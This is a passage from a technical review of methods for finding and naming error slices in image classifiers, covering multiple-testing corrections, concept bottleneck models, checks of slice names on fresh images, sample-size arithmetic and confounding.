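Requiring a large drop in accuracy helps only if the slices are big enough. HiBug2's ResNet18 classifier was right on 78% of test images. In a random group of ten images, a classifier with that accuracy gets five or fewer right 4.8% of the time, and a score that low is enough for HiBug2 to report an error slice. The 20-point rule is therefore about as lenient as a 5% significance test for HiBug2's smallest slices. In a random group of 50, a drop that large happens only about 0.1% of the time.

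In the animal experiment, PRIME had stricter rules, which required at least 30 images and a 30-point drop in accuracy. If accuracy for a class is 82%, a random group of 30 images shows such a drop about seven times in 100,000. But 100 tags give about four million combinations of up to four tags. Most are too rare to reach 30 images, yet even 100,000 eligible combinations would produce about seven false alarms per class. The rule against superfluous tags doesn't remove these false alarms, because a group that does badly by chance usually belongs to larger groups with ordinary accuracy.

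The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 760 tests, a slice would need a p-value below 0.00007, and many small but real slices would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k / 760, and keeps the first k slices. For k to be 20, for example, the twentieth p-value must be at most 0.0013. Under fairly general conditions, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the kept slices to 5%.

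Zhang and colleagues tried a version of GH-ESD that uses a rank correlation between c and the errors instead of the steepest slope. It was about as accurate as the original, and they report that its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The auditor can also hold out half the data for checking, as D5 does. Of 38 false alarms, about two would pass a second 5% test. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how large each gap is, as HiBug's results show. Its designers took slices on which validation accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's average, then measured accuracy on other images that matched the descriptions:

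| Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy on new images from these slices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 90.7% | 80.4% | 10.3 points |
| Retail products | 77.8% | 53.9% | 23.9 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.3% | 77.4% | 9.9 points |

Many of the slices must be real, since a gap remained in every task. But in two of the three tasks, the gap was only about half the minimum required for a slice to qualify, probably because some slices had qualified partly by chance.

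Rezaei and colleagues also checked PRIME's combinations on unseen images with the same tags. Accuracy dropped on those images too, and requiring larger groups and bigger drops made the results more consistent. HiBug2 uses separate data to evaluate retrained models, but this doesn't show how many of its 1,086 slices were false alarms.

A statistical correction or a second dataset removes chance findings, but not attributes that reliably accompany the errors without causing them. For example, apes hanging from branches may also be smaller in the picture or more often in shade, and a new set of photographs would show the same pattern.

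### Familiar biases and wrong tags

A language model tends to list attributes that people often write about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HiBug may miss failures because ChatGPT leaves out some attributes, and that ChatGPT may suggest nothing relevant for an uncommon task. They let users add attributes by hand. Ghosh and colleagues object that HiBug gives ChatGPT no information from the dataset, so its suggestions stay superficial.

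Popular benchmarks are poor at revealing this weakness, because their planted attributes are well known. Some of GH-ESD's prompts also give strong hints. The Waterbirds prompt includes the fact that the dataset's makers moved the birds onto different backgrounds, and the NICO++ prompt lists all six contexts that define the slices. On the most skewed version of NICO++, GH-ESD reaches a precision-at-10 of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for FACTS. This shows that GH-ESD can match images to known contexts, but not that it would have proposed those contexts without the list.

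The same prompt may explain why the choice of language model made so little difference. Scores were 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any of these models could repeat six contexts from a prompt, so the similar scores may not support the researchers' conclusion that the method is robust.

HiBug2 compares images, which can produce less predictable attributes, such as whether the picture contains a man-made object. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something like a zoo fence was visible. HiBug2 also predicts error slices that the validation set may not contain, either by replacing a tag in a known slice with a similar one or by asking GPT for difficult combinations. For image classification, GPT's suggestions led to harder slices, with performance 18.4% below average compared with 7.6% for replaced tags. For object detection, replaced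 tags led to harder slices, at 64.6% below average compared with 18.0% for GPT's suggestions, so suggestions based on general knowledge of what is hard can miss a particular model's weaknesses.

A good list of attributes doesn't help if the images are tagged incorrectly. For GH-ESD, the model that matched images to hypotheses mattered much more than the model that wrote the hypotheses. On NICO++, precision-at-10 was 0.51 when SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, did the matching, 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.71 with GPT-4o.

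Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average accuracy. This is reasonable for large slices if the mistakes are random. Suppose a classifier gets 50% of images right in snow and 90% elsewhere. If 30% of the images tagged "snow" contain no snow, the measured accuracy is 62%, so the gap looks smaller but is still visible.

Tagging errors that aren't random can create an accuracy gap where none exists. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of images right with or without snow, but the tagger mistakes some overexposed images for snowy ones, and the classifier gets only 40% of those right. If they make up 30% of the images tagged as snowy, accuracy on that slice is 75%. An auditor would see a 15-point gap and wrongly attribute it to snow. The auditor can detect this problem by checking a sample of the tags by hand and comparing how often they are wrong for correctly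 classified and misclassified images.

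## Taking the name from the model's own concepts

Domino and B2T use outside models to name error slices. Suppose two classifiers misclassify the same waterbirds, one because it relies on the background and the other because it misjudges the birds' size. Each method receives the same images and predictions for both classifiers, so it gives both faults the same name. A better captioner wouldn't help, because the images don't show why each classifier failed.

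Konforti and colleagues object to such names for this reason, and add that an outside model may bring in social biases. Their method, CB-SLICE, takes names from the audited model's own concepts, so the audited model must be a concept bottleneck model. In this kind of classifier, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a concept encoder gives a probability for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and a label predictor then derives the class from these concepts. A person can overwrite a concept and rerun the label predictor to see how much the prediction depends on that concept.

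### From concept scores to a named slice

CB-SLICE needs held-out images with labels for the class and for every concept. It keeps only the images that the model misclassifies, and first looks for the concepts that most affect their predictions. The score for this comes from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, who used it to decide which concepts an expert should check first. It is called the expected change in target prediction:

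T = (1 − p) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + p · D(y₁ ‖ y)

Here p is the probability the encoder gives the concept, and y is the model's current class probabilities. Setting the concept to "absent" changes them to y₀, and setting it to "present" changes them to y₁. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. T is therefore the average change in the prediction from setting the concept, with "present" weighted by p and "absent" by 1 − p.

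Konforti and colleagues' label predictor accepts only yes-or-no concepts, so one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7. The concept counts as present, and the model predicts "waterbird" with probability 0.8. If setting the concept to "absent" lowers this to 0.3, the divergence is 0.58 and T is 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17. If the encoder had given the concept a probability of 0.99, T would be only 0.006, although setting it to "absent" would still reverse the prediction. The score therefore tends to be higher for concepts with uncertain probabilities, and it can be low for a concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence.

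For each class, CB-SLICE averages T over the errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the errors by their scores for these concepts, using a mixture model similar to Domino's. Two extra terms favor clusters whose members share both their true and their predicted concepts. For example, a slice might contain small birds that the encoder misclassified as medium-sized.

To name a slice, CB-SLICE again sets each concept to "absent" and "present", but now measures how much this changes an image's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the name. CB-SLICE marks each one as present or absent, so a name can also include an absent concept, such as "no forest".

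This last score measures what the images in the slice have in common, which may differ from what made the model fail. Only the first step connects the name to the wrong prediction. An auditor can test that connection directly by correcting the named concept on every image in the slice and counting how many predictions become correct.

### Encoder errors and label errors

The name also records whether the encoder predicted each concept correctly, which helps locate the fault. Konforti and colleagues built a dataset of paired handwritten digits from 0 to 3, whose sum the model has to predict. In one slice, the encoder predicted a 2 when the digit on the right was a 3, so the model predicted a sum of 5 instead of 6. The remedy would be more examples of 3s that look like 2s.

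In another slice, the encoder read both digits correctly as 1, but the label predictor got the sum wrong. The researchers had coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red, and this slice contained the uncoloured ones. Rarity alone can explain the errors, although this looks like a correlation slice. The training set had 25 uncoloured (1, 1) pairs and 25 (2, 2) pairs, and the bottleneck models got every pair of both kinds wrong, even though the (2, 2) pairs had no link to colour.

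### Comparison with other methods

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four earlier methods on bottleneck models trained in two ways. In sequential training, the encoder is finished before the label predictor starts to learn, while in joint training both learn together. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The figures are precision-at-10, averaged over five runs:

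| Dataset and training | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Waterbirds, joint | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, sequential | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| CelebA, joint | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift, sequential | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| MetaShift, joint | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

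CB-SLICE has the highest score in every row except sequential MetaShift, where it ties with GEORGE. On the digits with sequential training, it scores 0.95, and the next-best method, HiBug2, scores 0.50.

Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from sorting only errors. The two planted groups make up about 5% of the Waterbirds validation images but a much larger share of the mistakes. The jointly trained model's group accuracies imply that about 79% of the misclassified landbirds were on water and 28% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land. Ten images picked at random from each set of errors would therefore score about 0.53 on average, without any clustering. CB-SLICE's score of 0.83 is well above that, while Domino's 0.62 is much closer to it. CB-SLICE also formed ten slices on Waterbirds and Domino only four, which gave CB-SLICE more chances of a good match.

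The concept labels give CB-SLICE another advantage. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added the four backgrounds to a list of 112 bird features, so the encoder learned the planted attribute, background, from labels. An auditor with those labels could just compare accuracy across backgrounds. HiBug2 received the same labels, but Konforti and colleagues made it search all classes together instead of one at a time. That makes waterbirds on land harder to isolate, because most birds on land are landbirds that the model classifies correctly.

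For the names, which are the reason for using a bottleneck model, the evidence consists of examples.

### "Medium size" or water?

In the main example, from Waterbirds, the bottleneck models classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a water background doesn't by itself make them fail. In one slice of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, the encoder had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, and nearly all of those that also have a lake in the background do. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the combination of size and background misled the model. In another slice of landbirds, the wrong concepts were "medium size", "no black bill" and "no small size", while the outside models offered background words such as "beach" and "ocean".

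These names are more specific than "water", but they don't show that water matters less. The jointly trained model misclassified 0.3% of landbirds on land and 19.4% of landbirds on water. Since the birds are cut-outs pasted onto the backgrounds, the background is the most likely reason for this difference. It may also cause the encoder to predict the wrong size. A photograph seldom shows how large a bird is, so the encoder has to infer size from other features, and in the training images water usually appears with waterbirds, which are often medium-sized. The water would then lead the encoder to predict "medium size", and that prediction would contribute to the wrong classification. An auditor could test this by pasting the same birds onto land and checking whether the encoder still predicts "medium size".

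In a second example, a model was trained to predict the sex of people in CelebA. For a slice of women whom the model misclassified as men, B2T produced the word "native" and Domino produced "man". Konforti and colleagues consider both explanations incorrect and warn that they could mislead people trying to fix the model. An auditor learns nothing useful about the classifier from "native", and the word could encourage a stereotype. "Man" is also a false description, but the error is understandable. The researchers had written Domino's candidate phrases in pairs, such as "a photo of a male with blonde hair" and the same phrase for a female. If the misclassified women looked less like typical women in the dataset, subtracting the class average would favour the male version.

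### What a concept score responds to

A name taken from the model's own concepts is only as reliable as the encoder. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on CUB, the photo dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds. Hiding the part of the bird that a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that was completely covered.

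In the usual version of CUB, every image of a species has the same concept labels, even when a labelled feature isn't visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with the annotations of each image in only about 82% of cases. An encoder can therefore do well by recognising the species and predicting its typical features. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted an encoder to small patches of the image, it often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. CB-SLICE's bird concepts come from the same 112-concept version of CUB.

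*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. Changing the unit may therefore change more than the concept. CB-SLICE's yes-or-no concepts limit how much extra information reaches the label predictor, but the encoder can still use the wrong evidence for its answer.

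Training a model on where each concept appears in an image can help. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, trained an encoder with outlines of the region that each concept refers to. They also blurred regions during training, so that a concept's score would drop more when its own region was blurred than when another was. On six datasets, the evidence for a concept came from the correct region more often than in twelve other bottleneck models, even when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and outlines. But a concept such as "medium size" has no region of its own to outline.

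### Which model the name explains

CB-SLICE can't name an attribute missing from the concept list. If nobody had labelled the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the errors on water would have appeared only under bird features such as size. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concept labels may weaken the method. For MetaShift, they had CLIP assign the labels, so the explanation again depends on an outside model.

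Most deployed classifiers aren't bottleneck models, so an auditor would usually have to train one on the same data and hope that it fails in the same way. The accuracies on the planted groups suggest that it may not:

| Group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, sequential | Bottleneck, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
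| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors on dogs indoors as either bottleneck model. It therefore got right at least half of the images that each bottleneck model got wrong, and the explanations of those errors don't apply to it. But when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of bird photographs, their bottleneck models made substantially fewer errors than a standard model.

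For slices that nobody planted, Konforti and colleagues offer only examples as evidence, because there is no known answer to compare the slices with. The misread 3s are convincing because anyone can see the digit and check the sum. For a slice of faces or birds, a plausible list of concepts is much weaker evidence.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

An alternative is to look for concepts inside an ordinary network, without concept labels. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them through a series of layers. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as wheels or a blue surface.

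The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

w = ⟨Σₗ dₛ,ₗ , eₜ⟩

where dₛ,ₗ is what s adds to the computation at layer l, eₜ is the pattern that activates t, and the brackets stand for the dot product. The sum runs over the layers between them. The weights are the same for every image, so the links describe the model in general. To find spurious concepts, the researchers take the feature that contributes most to a class and look for features that have strong links to it but are seldom active on images of the class. For freight cars they found "graffiti", and for hummingbirds "bird feeder". Both agree with earlier research.

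Two classes provide little evidence, and the criterion has a weakness. Chen, Li and Peng note that features that are rarely active together can have strong links because many features share the same channels. To map the model's general behaviour, they therefore multiply each link by how often both features are active. Switching off the ten most important features on this map lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, while switching off the ten with the strongest unadjusted links lowered it to 0.48. A strong link to a rarely active feature could be a shortcut or an accident, and the auditor has to switch the feature off to find out.

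The criterion could also miss the water in Waterbirds, because most of the waterbird images contain water. The researchers reduced this risk by combining images of a class from three datasets. For Waterbirds, they used a different procedure, which compares images with known backgrounds and switches off the features that matter for only one kind of background. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 0.22. The selected features clearly affect the predictions, but the same pattern would appear if the model had only become more likely to predict "waterbird". Results for landbirds on water would distinguish this from reduced reliance on the background.

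*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also searches a frozen model for the spurious attribute without labels for it. It breaks the model's internal activations into concept directions, then picks out the suspicious directions using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

A feature found this way has no name, unlike a concept in a bottleneck model. Chen, Li and Peng display the images that activate the feature most, and a person decides what the images have in common. The name "graffiti" is therefore a person's interpretation of those images, and the feature might instead respond to bright paint or lettering in general.

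## Checking a name against fresh real images

An auditor can test a name by collecting new images that fit it and measuring how often the audited model gets them wrong. The same test works whether the name comes from CLIP, a captioner or a person looking at pictures. It shows whether the name predicts failures, but not whether the named attribute causes them.

### The procedure

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked names that people had written for groups of errors. Suppose the model's task is to detect broccoli and the name is "broccoli on pizza". The auditor turns the name into a description such as "a photo of broccoli and pizza", and CLIP ranks the broccoli images by their similarity to it. A person then checks the top-ranked images and keeps those that match. Johnson and colleagues checked the top 80 and kept up to 40.

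Deciding which images match a name requires written rules. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required a person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They based the rules on the images that the name's author had marked as matching. While sorting, they didn't know which method had produced the slice or how often the model had failed on the marked images. Someone who knows that the model missed the giraffe in a doubtful image might be quicker to accept that image as a match.

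The last step is to compute the performance gap, which is the accuracy on the whole class minus the accuracy on the matching images. The class includes the matching images, so the gap is smaller for common attributes. If a share p of the class has the attribute,

gap = (1 − p) × (accuracy without the attribute − accuracy with it)

Suppose the model gets 90% of images right without the attribute and 50% with it. The gap between its accuracy on the whole class and its accuracy on images with the attribute is 36 points if a tenth of the images have the attribute, but only 20 points if half do. An attribute found in 80% of the class can't produce a gap above 20 points, even if the model fails on every image that has it and on no others. For common attributes, it is better to compare images with the attribute directly to images without it.

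CLIP handles negation poorly, so for a name such as "no chest drain", the auditor can instead rank the images by similarity to "chest drain" and check the lowest-ranked ones, much as LADDER does.

### Fifteen people and 180 names

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people who look at a slice describe a group on which the model really does badly. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and made four slices per object with each of three methods. The methods were Domino, PlaneSpot (which clusters the audited model's own features and confidence) and random selection from the errors.

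Fifteen computer science students each saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices and wrote one description per slice. Three students described each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 names. The researchers counted a name as correct if its performance gap was more than 20 points.

For 44 of the names, they found fewer than 15 matching images and left the name out. Of the other 136, 51% were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% is a useful baseline, since people who look at unsorted errors already name a real weak spot about a third of the time.

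People wrote these names, so the 73% reflects how well Domino groups errors rather than how well it describes them. It isn't comparable with the 35–41% for Domino's own first phrases, which had to match a planted attribute.

The students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent names for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different names for 30%. The standard for agreement was lenient, since two names counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. An auditor who asks one person to name a slice may get a name that another person wouldn't have chosen, so collecting several names and checking each is worthwhile.

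### A name can fit the slice and still be wrong

The students also marked which of the 20 images matched their description. On average, 13 matched for Domino and PlaneSpot slices and 9 for random errors. A good fit did not predict whether the name was correct, though many researchers had taken it as a sign that a slice was useful. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and the performance gap was 0.08. Among names that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all names for the two algorithms' slices.

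Johnson and colleagues explain that the algorithms search for errors, so they can pick the failures out of a group that the model mostly handles well. Suppose the model detects the giraffe in 170 of 200 photographs of giraffes with zebras, or 85%, about the same rate as in other photographs of giraffes. An algorithm might collect 20 of the 30 misses. All 20 images fit the name "giraffe with zebras" and the model fails on every one, but the name is wrong because the model doesn't miss giraffes more often when zebras are present.

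Gao and colleagues tested Domino's descriptions on a strong ImageNet classifier. One description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom," was clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

The correlation comes from about 85 names, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.29. Random error in the measured gaps would also pull it towards zero. A modest link between fit and correctness is therefore still possible, but the strong link an auditor would need in order to skip the check is unlikely.

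The students did not see the images that fit their description and that the model got right. Several asked to see more images, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should retrieve counterexamples. Some later tools partly do this. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a system for object detectors that clusters only the errors but uses nearby correct detections to estimate how important each cluster is. SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), is meant to find every example that fits a description, so the auditor can measure accuracy on the whole group.

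### How the search affects the verdict

CLIP's top results aren't typical of a class. The model in the user study detected broccoli in 58% of all broccoli images, but in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli". Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher, and that these are also easier for the model. For skis, the detection rate was lower in the top 100 (62%) than in the whole class (74%).

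They reasoned that the images matching a name would also be unusually clear, since CLIP had retrieved those too. For their main results, they therefore used the top 100 images as the reference instead of the whole class. The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. If the model gets 60% right on images that match a name for broccoli, the gap is 28 points against the top 100 and −2 points against the whole class.

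They repeated the analysis with the whole class as the reference, and again with a contrastive search, which ranks images by how much better they fit "a giraffe with zebras" than "a giraffe". The table gives the share of correct names:

| Source of the slices | Ordinary search, top 100 as reference | Ordinary search, whole class as reference | Contrastive search, whole class as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
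| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the three methods never changes, so the evidence that Domino helps is fairly robust. The absolute figures are less robust, because Domino's share ranges from 53% to 89% depending on how the researchers searched for images. In a small trial with five names, 75% of the images from the contrastive search matched the name, compared with 48% from the ordinary search. But the model was right on only 30% of the matching images from the contrastive search, compared with 47% from the ordinary one, so the contrastive search seems to favour difficult examples.

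An auditor can avoid this problem by taking a random sample of the class and marking which images have the attribute. If a tenth of the class has it, a sample of 500 images will contain about 50 that have it. This takes more work than checking 80 search results, but it measures accuracy on ordinary images with and without the attribute.

### How many images are enough

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n images is √(a(1 − a)/n). Johnson and colleagues accepted as few as 15 matching images. With 15 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/15) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points.

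The reference accuracy is also an estimate. If it is 70%, measured on 100 images, its standard error is 4.6 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(12.9² + 4.6²) = 13.7 points. A measured gap of 20 points then has a 95% interval from about −7 to 47 points. Because this interval includes zero, the gap is only weak evidence that the model does worse on these images.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated test scores to show that the usual formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. If a model got all 15 images wrong, for example, the formula would give a standard error of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval here would run from 0% to 20%.

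With so few images, the 20-point rule is often wrong. Suppose the class accuracy is exactly 70%, so a name passes if the model gets seven or fewer of 15 images right. A name with a true gap of 10 points would pass 21% of the time, and one with a true gap of 30 points would fail 21% of the time. The samples in the user study had 15 to 40 images, so chance probably caused some names to be wrongly counted as "correct" and others to be wrongly rejected.

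To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, an auditor needs a standard error of about 20/2.8 = 7.1 points, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% test) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). With accuracy near 50%, this takes about 50 matching images if the class accuracy is known precisely, and about 85 if that accuracy is itself estimated from only 100 images. Showing that a gap exceeds 20 points, not just zero, takes more images. A measured gap of 30 points needs roughly 90 matching images before its confidence interval excludes 20, even with a precise class accuracy. Larger samples reduce only random error, so they don't correct for a search that favours easy or difficult images.

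### AdaVision's topics against Domino's descriptions

Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on Domino's automatic descriptions and on topics people had found with AdaVision, the tool that lets a person steer an image search towards failures. They used six ImageNet classes: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. Each method supplied five descriptions per class. The AdaVision topics came from one 20-minute session per class, and one of the researchers ran two of the sessions.

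For each description, the researchers searched the LAION-5B collection, skipped images that didn't fit, and counted failures among the first 50 that did. They left out images that AdaVision's users had already seen. A prediction counted as a failure only if the predicted object was nowhere in the picture. The researchers audited ViT-H/14, a large and accurate classifier, and the weaker ResNet-50. Domino's descriptions came either from templates filled in by a language model or from a captioner.

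| Description | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captioner | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the advantage as failure rates two to three times higher, though on ViT-H/14 the ratio is between three and four. The averages exclude Domino descriptions that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or that missed the class. These made up 61.6% of the descriptions from templates and 33.3% of those from the captioner.

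Domino's descriptions did point to somewhat harder images for ViT-H/14, with failure rates at least five times the rate for the class name alone. The researchers still consider Domino's failure rates close to the baseline. They exceed it by only 6 to 7 points for ViT-H/14 and 5 to 10 for ResNet-50, far too little to pass the 20-point test. AdaVision's topics pass it on average, with gaps of 27 and 41 points.

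The design gave AdaVision a large advantage. Its users could search billions of images, whereas Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. ViT-H/14 misclassified 11.5% of those images, or about six per class on average, and Domino had to form five slices from them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of a person with a huge image collection than of the quality of Domino's clustering.

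AdaVision's topics also produced similar failure rates on images from another source. On these topics, ViT-H/14 failed on 27.4% of held-out LAION-5B images and 23.3% of images from Google Image Search. Users had found the topics by testing only ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 failed on them twice as often, which suggests that many of the topics describe images that are hard for any classifier.

### Names written by language models

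A language model can suggest names much faster than people can check them, and researchers often report only an average across all the names. Chen and colleagues, for example, report an average accuracy drop of 18.4% for the slices GPT predicted. If this drop is relative, as in their repair results, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to about 64%. In *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (2024), slices found with a language model in six broad ImageNet classes had an average error rate of 47.39%, about four points higher than for slices found with Domino.

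Neither average shows how many of the names are right. A 14-point average gap could mean that every name marks a group with a gap of about 14 points, or that half the names mark groups with a 28-point gap and the rest mark groups with no gap.

GH-ESD tests each hypothesis separately. Zhang and colleagues report that "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while "cars occluded severely by trees" remained undecided because too few objects matched. Auditors also need an undecided verdict, because almost a quarter of the names in the user study had too few matching images to judge whether they were right.

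Which images count as fresh depends on where the name came from. If a language model wrote it from the task description alone, it hasn't been fitted to the model's errors, so the auditor can use the original test set. If it came from a slice or from captions of misclassified images, the auditor needs other images. Johnson and colleagues searched the same test set the algorithms had sorted, and they don't mention removing the images the students had seen. Any that remained would have made the names look better than they were.

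*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) also uses a language model to write hypotheses from captions of difficult images, but tests them by editing existing images and measuring how the classifier's output changes. This avoids searching for new photographs, but the auditor must check that each edit left the object intact.

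## Why a named attribute can track errors without causing them

A name can pass the check on fresh images and still be wrong about the cause. "Flower", the keyword that Bias-to-Text produced for misclassified ants, makes a convenient example. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ant images, 200 of which show flowers. The classifier errs on 50% of images where the ant is small and 10% where it is large, whatever else is in the picture. Photographers who include a flower tend to stand further back, so the ant is small in 180 of the 200 flower images but in only 120 of the other 800. With these made-up figures, the errors are:

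| | Small ant | Large ant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flowers | 90 of 180 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| Without flowers | 60 of 120 (50%) | 68 of 680 (10%) | 128 of 800 (16%) |
| All | 150 of 300 (50%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

Accuracy is 78% on all ants and 54% on ants with flowers, a 24-point gap that passes the 20-point rule. Yet adding or removing a flower doesn't change the model's predictions. Retraining on more images of ants on flowers could still seem to confirm that flowers cause the errors, because most of those images would show small ants.

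Among ants of similar size, the error rate is the same with or without flowers, which is 50% for small ants and 10% for large ones. Statisticians call size a confounder here because it affects the errors and is unevenly distributed between images with and without flowers.

### What counts as a cause

An attribute causes a model's output, in the sense that matters for an audit, if the output would change when only that attribute changed. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, apply this idea to errors. Let eᵢ(1) be 1 if the model gets image i wrong with the attribute present, and 0 if it gets it right. Let eᵢ(0) be the same for the image without the attribute. Over n images, the average effect on errors is

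effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [eᵢ(1) − eᵢ(0)]

The flowers have zero effect on the errors, although the error rates with and without them differ by 30 points. Measuring the effect for an image requires results both with and without the flower, but ordinary data contain only one version of each photograph. Comparing two groups uses other photographs in place of the missing version, and these may differ in more than the flower.

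A model can rely on an attribute even if adding that attribute to images doesn't change its overall error rate. If adding flowers made 100 wrong predictions right and 100 right ones wrong, the error rate would stay the same even though 200 predictions had changed. An auditor should therefore count changed predictions as well as errors.

Reliance is also different from the attribute's link to the true label. That link is a property of the data, and an auditor can count how often flowers appear with bees and with ants without running a model. A strong link doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained classifiers to detect one object of a pair and varied how often the other object appeared with it. At the extreme, 97.5% of the training images with the second object also contained the first.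 For 5 of the 13 pairs, this correlation hardly reduced accuracy on test data where the two objects were independent, so these classifiers evidently did not rely on the second object.

### What matching requires

Matching means comparing images that have the named attribute with images that lack it but are alike in other attributes. It works only if the auditor has measured the right third attribute. If brightness were unrelated to the ants' size, matching on brightness would not reduce the 30-point difference.

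The measurement must also be accurate. Suppose a tagger gets the ant's size wrong in 20% of images, at random. Among ants tagged as small, the error rate would then be 49% with flowers and 27% without, because many of the "small" ants without flowers would really be large. Even if only 5% of the tags were wrong, the gap would be 9 points, and the auditor might blame the flowers for it.

Finally, each comparison needs enough images. Only 20 images show a large ant with a flower, and 2 errors in 20 give a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 30%, so matching can't show whether flowers matter for large ants. If every ant with a flower were small, the comparison for large ants would be impossible.

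Face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, make more mistakes on women than on men. They more often match photographs of two different women, and more often fail to match two photographs of the same woman. The gap remained when researchers balanced mugshot-style photographs for other attributes (pose, expression, make-up and hair over the forehead), singly and together.

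In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) studied baldness, facial hair and how much of the image hair covered. Software found facial hair in 70% of the photographs of white men and 90% of those of Black men, but in almost none of those of women. Two men look less alike, and are harder to confuse, if only one has a beard. When the researchers left out bald and bearded faces and balanced the amount of the face hidden by hair across men and women, the accuracy gap between the sexes largely disappeared. This held for two systems, one of them trained on equal numbers of men and women.

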